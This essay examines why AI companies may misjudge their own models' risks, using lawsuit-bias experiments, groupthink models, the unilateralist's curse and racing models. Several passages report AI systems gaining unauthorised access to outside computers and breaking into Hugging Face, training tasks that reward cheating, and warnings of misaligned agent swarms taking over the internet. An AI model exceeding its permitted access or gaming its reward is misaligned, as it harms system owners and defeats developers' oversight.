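People can be overconfident even when they have no stake in the answer. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, describe a 1980 study in which Asher Koriat and colleagues reduced overconfidence by asking people to list arguments against their own predictions. Regulators and academics can be overconfident too, so moving a decision out of the company wouldn't solve the problem. Someone convinced that a model is dangerous can neglect contrary evidence as easily as someone convinced that it is safe, so overconfidence alone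 doesn't explain why companies would underestimate risk more than their critics do.

### One lawsuit, two predictions

People inside a firm may underestimate its risks because of motivated reasoning. Some of the best-known evidence for motivated reasoning comes from experiments based on a road accident in Texas, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. The researchers gave every student the same case file, assigned each to one side, and asked them to predict what a judge who had read the file would award. The judge awarded $30,560. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes a 1993 version with 160 students, in which students on the plaintiff's side predicted an average of $14,527 more than those on the defendant's side. Because the sides were assigned at random, being on a particular side must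 have caused the difference.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer told some students their side before they read the file, and told others only after they had read it and made their predictions. Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle, with legal costs rising every five minutes until they did. According to Landeo's *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (2014), pairs who knew their sides from the start made predictions that were further apart and were less likely to settle.

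The first result isn't surprising, since students who didn't yet have a side had no reason to favour one. But by the time they negotiated, all the students had a side and money at stake, and those who had read the file without a side still found it easier to agree. This suggests that much of the bias from having a stake arises while people are taking in the evidence. The students in the 1993 experiment remembered more of the arguments for their own side and expected a judge to find those arguments stronger. People who base an estimate on such a selection can feel they are being impartial.

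When people learn which side they are on may matter less than the original experiment suggested. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their side early again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller. Hippel and Hoeppner considered the replication a success, although their statistical analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect.

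Employees of an AI company know who employs them before they see any test results. The company could ask them to interpret results without telling them which company's model was tested, but they could often guess.

### Bias without a motive

*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2019) studied nearly 400 law students who argued an insider-trading case in a mock Supreme Court hearing. Over 50 percent of those who argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than 20 percent of those who argued against it. Most of the students had learned which side they were on less than an hour before making their predictions. Reminding some of them to answer as neutral observers had no detectable effect.

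By then the hearing was over and the students had nothing to gain from favouring their side. Because the bias persisted anyway, Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning". The bias may arise because people fit scattered arguments into a single coherent story, and their role determines which story they start with.

If this is right, paying safety staff a fixed salary instead of shares isn't enough to make their risk estimates unbiased, because their work may still lead them to see the evidence as the company does.

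### Paying people to be right

Under liability law, a company that misjudges its risks can expect to lose money, so it has an incentive to be accurate. Several experiments have tested whether paying people for accuracy removes the bias.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, first studied 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each read five cases in which a company had pushed the limits of the accounting rules. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who imagined working for an outside investor. Experience made no difference. This is suggestive but not strong evidence about professionals, because the cases were hypothetical and the auditors' own valuations didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

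In a second experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. They all read the same information about a company that was for sale. After advising their clients, the agents gave valuations that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

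The private valuations did not differ significantly between agents who received a flat fee, agents who shared in their client's success and agents who hoped for future business. Even agents with a flat fee favoured their clients, although this could only reduce their chance of the bonus, so they presumably believed what they wrote. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

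In a third experiment, agents could bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure. Fifty-seven percent of the agents took the bet, but only 25 percent were close enough to win it.

Offering more than three dollars didn't remove the bias either. Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, offered students €100 for correctly predicting the verdict in a simulated criminal case, and the students were still biased. A company that could owe billions has a far stronger reason to get its estimates right. Higher stakes may make people try harder, but this helps only if they know what they are doing wrong. Moore and colleagues make a similar argument about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which raised the penalties for accounting fraud in the United States. They add that an auditor feels pressure from the client every day, while punishment is distant and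 unlikely.

The effect of a role may be too small to defeat the case for liability. The buyers' agents valued the company at 70 percent of the professors' figure. A company's value isn't a probability, but if AI developers underestimated their risks by the same proportion, their optimism factor (k) would be 0.7, and liability would still do better than a uniform standard in Shavell's example.

A company may also be too optimistic about winning in court. Landeo describes a model, developed with Nikitin and Izmalkov, in which this optimism reduces spending on accident prevention. Because the two errors multiply, a company that estimates both the accident risk and its chance of having to pay at 70 percent of their true values will take care as if it saw only 49 percent of the risk. This raises the loss from about 70 cents to $3.27 per party, so the uniform standard would do better.

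### Warnings, lists and disclosure

Telling people about the bias doesn't seem to help. When Babcock and Loewenstein tried it, the students expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

Asking people to write down the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. Babcock and colleagues tested this on 98 business students, again with the Texas accident. The gap between the two sides' predictions fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 percent to 4 percent. The exercise is much like the one that reduced overconfidence in Koriat's study, so it might help with both problems.

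Later tests of the exercise were less successful. Stark and Milyavsky tried a similar one with 468 law students, who got better at predicting the award but still disagreed as much about what a fair settlement would be. At an AI company, listing the ways a model could cause harm might similarly improve the estimate of the risk without changing how much risk managers considered acceptable. Other researchers gave the exercise to practising lawyers in real cases, but it didn't reduce their overconfidence. The researchers suggested that people with more invested in the outcome may resist it. Employees who have spent a year building a model are probably more like those lawyers than like the students.

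Another common remedy is to make people disclose their conflicts of interest. Jamal, Marshall and Tan (2016), in *Does Disclosure of Conflict of Interest Increase or Decrease Bias?*, note that many governance reforms assume this reduces bias. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, in an article that Martin summarises, doubted it. They thought disclosure might even make auditors more biased, and that investors couldn't correct for the conflict accurately. People already know that AI companies profit from their models, so disclosing this would add little.

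### When denial spreads

Bias can also spread from one employee to another. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) models how this could happen even if everyone acts in their own interest. People in the model care about how they feel while they wait, as well as what eventually happens. Someone who gets bad news can avoid months of dread by explaining it away, but will then make worse decisions. Whether the relief is worth the worse decisions depends on what everyone else does.

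In a simplified example with invented numbers, an employee sees evidence that the company's main product is dangerous. If colleagues acknowledge the danger, they will fix most of the problem, and the employee's expected loss is 10 regardless of what the employee does. If they ignore it, the expected loss is 40. Suppose dreading a loss is half as bad as the loss itself. Denial removes the dread but adds a loss of 12, because the employee keeps putting effort into a product that will fail.

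| Colleagues | Loss the employee can't avoid | Dread from facing the facts | Cost of denial | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face the facts | 10 | 5 | 12 | Face the facts |
| Deny them | 40 | 20 | 12 | Deny them |

The employee suffers the loss in the second column whether they face the facts or deny them, so the loss affects that choice only through the dread it causes. If all the employees are in this position, they may all face the facts or all deny them on the same evidence. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

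Denial spreads only if it hurts other people. If colleagues are too optimistic about a difficult project but their persistence makes it more likely to succeed, the truth is less unpleasant for an employee, who then has less reason to avoid it. Bénabou also finds that denial tends to spread from leaders to their subordinates.

One remedy is to give people some power over the outcome. An employee who could stop the product alone, or get out before it failed, would have less to dread. A more frightening warning might not help. If it raised the unavoidable loss from 40 to 60 without changing the loss caused by denial, the employee would have even more reason to deny the risk. Punishing mistakes would work in this example only if it raised the loss caused by denial above 20.

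Employees of an AI company can resign, but resigning won't protect them from a catastrophe the company causes. The model is relevant to AI because some of the loss is hard to escape, but it doesn't show how common denial is. In slides on the model, Bénabou quotes the criticism of NASA's "optimistic organizational thinking" by the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The example is consistent with contagious denial, but the cause could also have been ordinary overconfidence, or managers never hearing the worst news.

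### How bad news gets lost on the way up

Suppose a company's testers have 20 reassuring findings about a new model and 20 worrying ones. Their report passes through three levels of management, and each level passes on all the reassuring findings it receives but only 70 percent of the worrying ones. The board receives all 20 reassuring findings and about seven worrying ones.

The managers may have had sensible reasons for each cut. Perhaps nobody had confirmed a finding, or an engineer was already working on a fix. Even if the board interprets what it receives correctly, it will still underestimate the risk. The officials who approved Challenger's launch underestimated its risk without knowing that the booster's manufacturer had at first advised against launching.

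An internal review doesn't necessarily correct a team's bias. In the third experiment by Moore and colleagues, agents checked their clients' valuations before the negotiation. About a third of the agents endorsed the valuations without reservation, and more than half of the rest told their clients to be more demanding. Some of this may have been ordinary bargaining advice, but reviewers who see their job as helping a team get its model released could behave the same way.

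To solve this problem, the board needs to see the original findings or hear directly from the testers. Making the board less biased wouldn't solve it. Direct access won't help if the testers are biased themselves, and managers may not welcome it. Bénabou points out that organisations benefit from morale, which gives them a reason to discourage dissent even when they need it.

### Specialists, worried staff and the cost of mistakes

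AI companies employ people whose whole job is to assess risk, but their experience may not make them more accurate than students in an experiment. Experience made no difference among the auditors, and Stark and Milyavsky cite a 2008 study of civil trials in California in which experienced lawyers misjudged settlement offers as often as others did.

But a role can also make people more alert to danger. In the experiments, people favoured whichever side they were given, so employees whose job is to find a model's dangers may be biased towards finding them. Spamann notes that such a bias can improve a prediction if it offsets another bias. A company with a strong safety team that can stop a release may therefore judge risks fairly well, even if none of its employees are impartial. The team's expertise is less reassuring if its job is to get models ready for release.

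Evidence of motivated reasoning doesn't prove that a company's risk estimates are too low. Some people join AI companies because they are afraid of AI, so their estimates may start high. The experiments measure how much a role changes people's estimates, not what they were before. Suppose an employee would have put some risk at 20 percent as an outsider, and joining the company halves that to 10 percent. If the true figure is 8 percent, the employee still overestimates the risk.

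This reply is more convincing about AI in general than about the company's own models. People who fear AI may choose an employer because they trust it to be careful. They could be pessimistic about the industry but too optimistic about their own company, which matters because a regulator would ask the company about its own models.

Mistakes cost money, so Cooper and Kovacic expect companies to correct their biases. But Babcock and colleagues argue that experience helps only if people notice their bias and can correct it. Lawyers who lose a case they expected to win can blame the judge, and it might take many such losses before they doubted their own judgment.

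In 61 percent of cases in the California study, plaintiffs got less at trial than the settlement they had turned down, by an average of $43,100. Defendants had to pay more than the settlement they had turned down in only 24 percent of cases, but the average difference was $1.14 million. Cases that reach trial probably include an unusual number of people who misjudged their chances, so the figures don't describe lawsuits in general. Still, defendants' experience is a poor guide to the risk of refusing to settle, because most of those who refused turned out to be right, while the rest lost heavily.

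When disasters are rare, experience can make a company's estimate of the risk less accurate for a while, even if the company reasons correctly. Suppose each release of a model carries a 1 percent risk of disaster, and the company thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.25 percent. The chance of 20 releases without a disaster is 82 percent if the risk is 1 percent and 95 percent if it is 0.25 percent. After such a run, the company should give the lower, incorrect figure a 54 percent chance, up from 50 percent.

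### Surveys of AI experts

The most direct test would be to compare risk estimates from AI company staff with those of outsiders. Recent surveys show how difficult this is. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI experts gave a median probability of 5 percent that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who attended an event at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50 percent to a similar question before the event began.

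The two surveys differed in wording and format, and AI advanced a great deal between them. The Harvard respondents had also chosen to attend an event about the dangers of AI. If a survey found a tenfold gap between company staff and outside researchers, the gap might likewise reflect who had joined the company or answered the survey, rather than motivated reasoning.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closer to the right comparison. It divides 111 AI experts into safety researchers, academics and industry professionals. But a safety researcher could work at Anthropic or at a university, and an industry professional could work for a company that has never trained an advanced model. A difference between these groups therefore wouldn't show how a stake in a model affects someone's judgment.

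Outside experts' views aren't a neutral standard for checking a firm's judgment either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collects the views of 272 specialists on 24 kinds of risk. It warns that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues, and that specialists may be less well calibrated than people with a record of accurate forecasts.

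None of these surveys compares insiders and outsiders well. They cover AI in general, whereas a regulator needs to know how well a company judges its own models. And nobody can yet check an estimate of extinction risk against the outcome.

A better study could follow the lawsuit experiments by giving staff at several AI companies the same file of test results on all their models and asking how likely each model is to fail in a particular way within six months. Suppose one company's staff put the risk at 10 percent for their own model and 20 percent for a rival's, while the rival's staff said 4 percent for their own and 8 percent for the first company's. The first group is more pessimistic overall, but each group thinks the other company's model is twice as likely to fail this way as its own, and they can't both be right about which is safer. Private knowledge might explain one such disagreement,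 but if staff at most of the companies favoured their own models, bias would be a more likely explanation.

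## What competition does to risk estimates

Suppose a model has a 12 percent chance of causing serious harm, and its developer won't release anything it thinks is riskier than 10 percent. The developer estimates the risk correctly and holds the model back. Then the developer learns that a rival will launch a similar model next month. It might cut its testing short or read the results more generously, and lower its estimate to 8 percent. Or it might keep the estimate at 12 percent and raise its threshold to 15 percent.

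Competition can also lead to a release without changing any company's estimate of the risk. If five companies have similar models and all estimate the risk honestly, they will still get different answers. Four might put it above 10 percent and wait, while the fifth puts it at 8 percent and releases its model. The public is then exposed to the risk because of the fifth company's estimate, even though the typical company's estimate may be quite accurate.

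### When the most optimistic company decides

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this selection problem the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) describes several well-meaning agents who each decide whether to take an action that would affect everyone. The action happens if even one of them takes it. Because each agent makes some error in judging the consequences, the action happens more often than it should, and adding agents makes this worse.

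If the companies' estimates are right on average, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the lower of two estimates will be 0.56s below the true risk on average. The average gap grows to 1.16s for the lowest of five estimates and 1.54s for the lowest of ten. The table applies this to the model with a 12 percent risk, assuming that s is 4 percentage points and every company's threshold is 10 percent.

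| Companies | Lowest estimate, on average | Chance that somebody releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 31% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 52% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 84% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 98% |

A single company would wrongly release the model about three times in ten. With ten companies, at least one almost certainly would, even though none of them is worse at judging risk than the single company. Van der Merwe and colleagues were describing this sort of effect when they compared AI releases to the winner's curse.

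Errors about small probabilities are often easier to describe as factors than as percentage points. If one standard deviation in companies' risk estimates is a factor of two, the most optimistic of five companies typically estimates the risk at about 45 percent of its true level, and the most optimistic of ten at about 34 percent. In Shavell's example, liability does worse than a uniform safety standard once injurers estimate the risk at less than about 60 percent of its true level. An industry of five unbiased companies could therefore fall below that threshold if the most optimistic one causes the harm.

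The calculation probably overstates the problem for AI, because the companies' errors aren't independent. They read the same research and run many of the same tests. If the correlation between any two companies' errors is 0.75, the lowest of five estimates is only 0.58 standard deviations below the truth on average. But the companies then share most of their error, so comparing their estimates won't reveal it.

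The first company to release may be less cautious than the others rather than more optimistic, or it may have finished its model first. If companies' thresholds for acceptable risk vary as much as their estimates do, the first of five to release underestimates the risk by 0.82s on average, and its threshold is above the average by the same amount.

Sharing the estimates would help, because the average of five independent estimates has no tendency to be too low and its typical error is only 0.45s. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest discussion or a vote among the agents. They also suggest that each agent correct for the curse by asking what it should believe if its decision turns out to be the one that matters. One of five companies with an estimate of 7 percent would assume that it was the most optimistic, add 1.16s and get 11.7 percent, so it would wait. But a company that does this alone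 leaves the decision to the most optimistic of the others. Giving every company a veto would create the opposite error, too much caution. If the true risk were 8 percent, a single company would approve the release 69 percent of the time, but all five would agree only 16 percent of the time.

One company's restraint can achieve little, as Anthropic's first model shows. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and held it back for fear of starting an arms race. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Anthropic released its own model after another company had released one, and Amodei thinks the world probably gained a few months. OpenAI may have been less worried about a race than Anthropic, or more willing to risk one, but in either case Anthropic's caution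 didn't determine when the race began.

### A race in which everyone knows the risk

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman show in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) that competition can be dangerous even if nobody underestimates the risks. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI won't cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If there is a disaster, every team gets a payoff of 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the losers get 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival.

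Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the other team can accept defeat, which gives it a 50 percent chance of getting 0.5, worth 0.25. But it could instead cut its own safety to just under 0.3 and win, which is worth almost 0.3. The leader expects this, so it lowers its safety to 0.4. Accepting defeat is now worth 0.2 to the other team, and winning would require safety just under 0.2, so it has nothing to gain by cutting further. In general:

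Leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity (at most 1)

The winner knowingly accepts a 60 percent chance of disaster. If its lead were only 0.1, it would accept 80 percent. Better estimates wouldn't help, because the estimates are already perfect and competition has raised the level of risk the team will accept. Armstrong and his co-authors also find that a disaster can become more likely when there are more teams, or when teams know about each other's capabilities, since a team that knows it is behind has more reason to take risks.

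### Less time, less evidence

Competition can also lower the estimate itself. The motivated reasoning seen in lawsuit experiments may get stronger when a company could lose its market. But a hurried company can become too optimistic even if its staff interpret every result fairly. Suppose a model has a flaw that shows up, on average, once in 1,000 tests. A team with time for 2,000 tests has a 14 percent chance of missing it, while a team that can run only 500 has a 61 percent chance. Finding nothing in 500 tests is therefore weaker evidence of safety than finding nothing in 2,000, but a team a week from launch may overlook the difference.

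The Financial Times interviewed more than 20 AI researchers, investors, academics and policy experts, and several thought that rapid progress and competition were making companies more likely to cut back on safety measures, according to 凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a more concrete example of hurry. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing simulated tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, faster than it could check them for flaws that reward cheating. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed an automated warning as a false alarm, so faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

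Anthropic doesn't blame its rivals for the hurry. In April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10 percent of those it was using. It already had much of this evidence but needed to slow down to examine it.

### What the companies wrote into their policies

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it watches for and the safeguards they require. A new clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and publicly acknowledge the change. It would also have to judge that the change didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

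The clause is mainly about the threshold, because a rival's release doesn't make OpenAI's own model safer. But a rival's release can reduce the harm that OpenAI's release adds. Suppose one poorly protected model gives criminals a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a second raises the chance to 11 percent. If each of two companies assumes the other will release its model anyway, each counts only one percentage point as its own contribution. Each is right about the difference its release makes, but together they take responsibility for only two percentage points of an 11 percent risk.

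The clause also allows a biased estimate, because OpenAI itself judges whether relaxing its safeguards would add much to the overall risk. It would make that judgment just after a rival had given it a commercial reason to conclude that the added risk is small. Still, the clause isn't evidence that OpenAI has relaxed its safeguards, only that it may.

Anthropic has made a larger change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks as its models improve. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry. One of them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s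 RSP v3.0*, is that developers of sufficiently capable models should make a strong case that they aren't adding much to the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic used to promise to follow some of these recommendations on its own, but now says only that it will work towards them.

The former policy was never quite as binding as it looked. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always change it, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the revision is a clear case of competition raising a risk threshold, because Anthropic now says openly that it may accept more risk because its rivals do.

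Anthropic's defence is a version of the selection argument. If a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. This could well be true. But every company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can use the same argument to keep going, and they can't all be right about being more careful.

A looser threshold may lead companies to report their risk estimates more honestly. Suppose a company has promised never to release a model with a risk above 10 percent, its staff think the risk is 12 percent, and the release is worth billions. If the promise is firm, the easiest way to release the model is to find a reason to say 9 percent. The company has less reason to change the number if it can openly accept 12 percent. The danger to the public is the same in both cases, but in the second a regulator sees the staff's actual estimate and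 can object to the risk.

### The slowdowns of 2026

Both companies say they slowed down in 2026, which suggests that competition does not always push risk estimates down or thresholds up. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays", and that monitoring alone uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers.

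OpenAI also raised a risk estimate when a lower one would have been convenient. In August it said that its coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. After OpenAI gathered more evidence, its *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached that level. This means the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating, which no earlier OpenAI model had received, required stronger safeguards.

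Anthropic was at first less willing to call for a pause. In mid-August it said its most capable models wouldn't need one if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks after its models gained unauthorised access to outside computers. It had also stopped some cybersecurity tests. The company had been more cautious here than its public position suggested.

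Those pauses followed embarrassing incidents, so they show that bad news can change a company's behaviour in the middle of a race, but the earlier risk estimates may still have been too low. Anthropic's next delay was a better test. In November Amodei announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, because it now required better security and alignment (getting the model to behave as intended). He said that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*), so Anthropic had apparently lowered the risk it would accept.

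During the slowdowns, OpenAI cut the computing power allotted to models of Astra's class by 59.2 percent, according to its figures for one week in August, which 凤凰网 reports. But other models got 17.2 percent more, which made up for about 85 percent of the cut. On those numbers, the total allotted fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI had mostly moved its computers to less dangerous work, which may have been the right precaution but was far from stopping.

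Six weeks is a more substantial delay in an industry where, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Even so, the delay is compatible with the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, in which a team that is ahead can give up some of that lead to improve safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic in September as winning the race. If Anthropic lost its lead, it might raise its threshold again.

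OpenAI fits the model less well, because Karpf thought it was behind, yet it has since said that it paused training and evaluation of its strongest models in September and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). Both claims come from OpenAI, but it would be odd for a company to tell investors falsely that it had fallen behind.

One explanation is that companies compete for staff as well as customers. Several of OpenAI's senior safety people had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have followed without a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes using this pressure deliberately. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then almost always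 become more interested in the practice. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it can counteract the commercial race to the bottom.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the recruiting tactic but sees a weakness. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise the practices they think it wants to hear about, which would give its rivals a false impression of what matters to recruits. Mowshowitz also doubts the larger strategy, because a company that stays ahead to set an example makes everyone else build more powerful AI faster. Competition for staff rewards precautions that researchers can see and approve of, which may not be enough.

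### Do developers exaggerate the danger?

Some critics think AI companies have reasons to overstate risk. Talk of danger advertises a product's power, may attract talented people, and can lead to rules that hurt smaller rivals. In October 2025 the investor David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. When Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026, Quartz wrote that it "also reads as a positioning statement". Sacks was still attacking Anthropic's views on regulation in August. Amodei defended those views that month, along with the way the company talks about risk (Kahn 2026).

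The following month, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warning that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He calls for companies to slow the improvement of their models, under rules that would eventually bind everyone. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was ahead, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf's main objection is that the industry shouldn't police itself, even if every warning is sincere.

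These criticisms concern warnings about AI in general, but a regulator who relies on a developer needs an accurate estimate of what a particular model will do if the company releases it. The incentives to exaggerate don't apply equally to such warnings and estimates.

A company that wants to impress investors has reason to say that its models are powerful enough to be dangerous, but not that it can't control them. It is therefore likely to rate its models' capabilities highly and express confidence in its safeguards. *Path to Astra* fits this pattern, since it announces an alarming capability and describes the safeguards for releasing the model. But a company telling the truth might write the same thing, and advertising alone wouldn't explain why OpenAI accepted weeks of delay.

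A company has more reason to be careful with its products when it recruits researchers who join because they are worried about AI. They may leave if the company releases something reckless, though only if they recognise the danger.

A company that wanted rules to burden its rivals would ask governments to require what it already does. Amodei's September essay partly fits this pattern, because in it he commits Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company and asks governments to require the same of others. He also writes that a coordinated slowdown would let companies work on safety without giving up "commercial advantage". A slowdown that preserves every company's position is most attractive to the one in the lead. Yet Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, which would be strange if the plan were simply a way to hold them back,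 though smaller companies might have more to fear from it.

Other parts of Amodei's position are hard to explain as self-protection. In a passage of the November essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that companies should be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulation. A company that wanted regulation to protect it from liability would ask for the opposite. The warnings have also hurt his company. The Next Web writes that no AI company has had its warnings "turned against it quite so brutally", in a timeline that runs from Amodei's January essay to an intervention by the White House.

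Companies that exaggerate the general danger of AI can still underestimate the risk of their own next product. Suppose an executive says that AI has a 25 percent chance of causing a catastrophe when the true figure is 10, and that the company's new model has a 2 percent chance of causing serious harm when the true figure is 8. A regulator who noticed the first error and divided all the executive's estimates by 2.5 would put the new model's risk at 0.8 percent, a tenth of the true figure.

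Amodei's argument combines alarm with confidence in this way. In the November essay, he says that AI's risks are serious but depend on how carefully people build it, and that the right choices can make them "very small". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But people who already believe that don't usually start AI companies, so those who run them will tend to be unusually confident in their own precautions, even if they worry about everyone else's.

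## Telling sincere optimism from concealment

A company that wrongly calls the risk from its own model very small may or may not believe the claim. Sincere optimism means stating a risk estimate that is too low but that the company believes. Strategic concealment means stating or implying a lower risk than the company believes, or withholding evidence of the risk. A company can conceal its view whether or not that view is accurate. If it privately estimates a risk at 10 percent but publicly says 2 percent, it is concealing its view, even if 2 percent happens to be right.

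A single report can involve both. Suppose the true risk is 20 percent, the company believes it is 10 percent, and it publishes 5 percent. Then:

Published ÷ true = (believed ÷ true) × (published ÷ believed) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Only the first ratio is the optimism factor, k. Someone who later learned the true risk would know that the published figure was a quarter of it, but couldn't tell from the two figures whether the company had known the full risk and understated it or had sincerely believed the figure it published.

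### Skipped tests and flattering methods

Cases where a company skips a test are harder to classify. A manager might decide not to commission a test that they think is equally likely to show a risk of 2 percent or 20 percent. Their estimate should be 11 percent, and skipping the test doesn't change that. If the company reports 11 percent, it is being honest, if careless. If it reports only that it has found no evidence of serious risk, that is concealment, because the statement is true but implies a lower risk than the manager believes.

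Another manager might skip the same test because they are confident it would show 2 percent, which is sincere optimism even if the confidence is unfounded. Offering each manager a free test with a public result could help tell them apart. The confident manager should welcome it, while the one who suspects bad news has a reason to refuse. A manager who refused even a free test with a secret result would presumably be avoiding the knowledge itself, like the employees in Bénabou's model who deny bad news to escape dread.

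A team can also believe its estimate after choosing a method that makes the risk look low. Suppose three ways of estimating a risk give 3, 8 and 12 percent. If the team used only the first because it seemed the soundest, its estimate is sincere. If it tried all three, persuaded itself that the first was best and published only that result, the estimate is still sincere, but the team has withheld evidence of a higher risk. The other methods may be so flawed that their results aren't evidence, but the team could still publish those results and explain the flaws. Readers could then judge the methods without having to judge the team's motives.

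### What a company believes

In the third case, a company's engineers estimate a risk at 20 percent, its executives sincerely estimate it at 5 percent, and the company publishes the executives' figure. Whether the company lied depends on what it believed, and philosophers disagree about what it means for a group to believe something.

On the joint-acceptance view, a group believes whatever its members openly agree to let stand as the group's position. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey rejects this view. Oxford University Press' *Group belief* illustrates the objection with a slightly fictionalised case in which the directors of the tobacco company Philip Morris all think smoking is dangerous, but agree for financial reasons that the official position is that it isn't. The joint-acceptance view implies that the company believes its official position and so isn't lying. Schwengerer (2022), in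 *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, replies that the objection isn't decisive. But the view would be of little use to a regulator, because directors could make a claim they all think is false count as the company's belief by passing a resolution.

Hormio (2022) argues in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint* that a group believes something if enough of the members with authority over the matter believe it in their roles. Even fewer members may be needed for the group to know something. A choir of 50 knows its autumn concert dates if the three members who book concerts know them. For an expert organisation's statement to be honest, it must not conflict with what the organisation knows, or with what its specialist teams believe, unless there is a coherent reason for the difference. The organisation must also have gathered its evidence in good faith.

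Hormio applies this to the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who announced in 2019 that climate change wasn't a top environmental crisis. The agency's scientists had written otherwise for years, and no new evidence had appeared. Hormio concludes that the agency lied, even if its head believed the statement.

By this standard, the company that published 5 percent also lied, unless its executives can explain why they overruled the engineers. An investigator could check this from documents, without having to establish what anyone believed. But "lie" is a misleading word for something the speaker believes, and threatening sincere executives with penalties for lying wouldn't correct their estimate. It is clearer to ask who believed what. The executives are sincere optimists about the risk. If they knew the engineers' figure and left it out of the report, they also concealed evidence.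 If the figure never reached them, they didn't deliberately lie or conceal evidence, and the failure was in the company's internal reporting.

### Three tests

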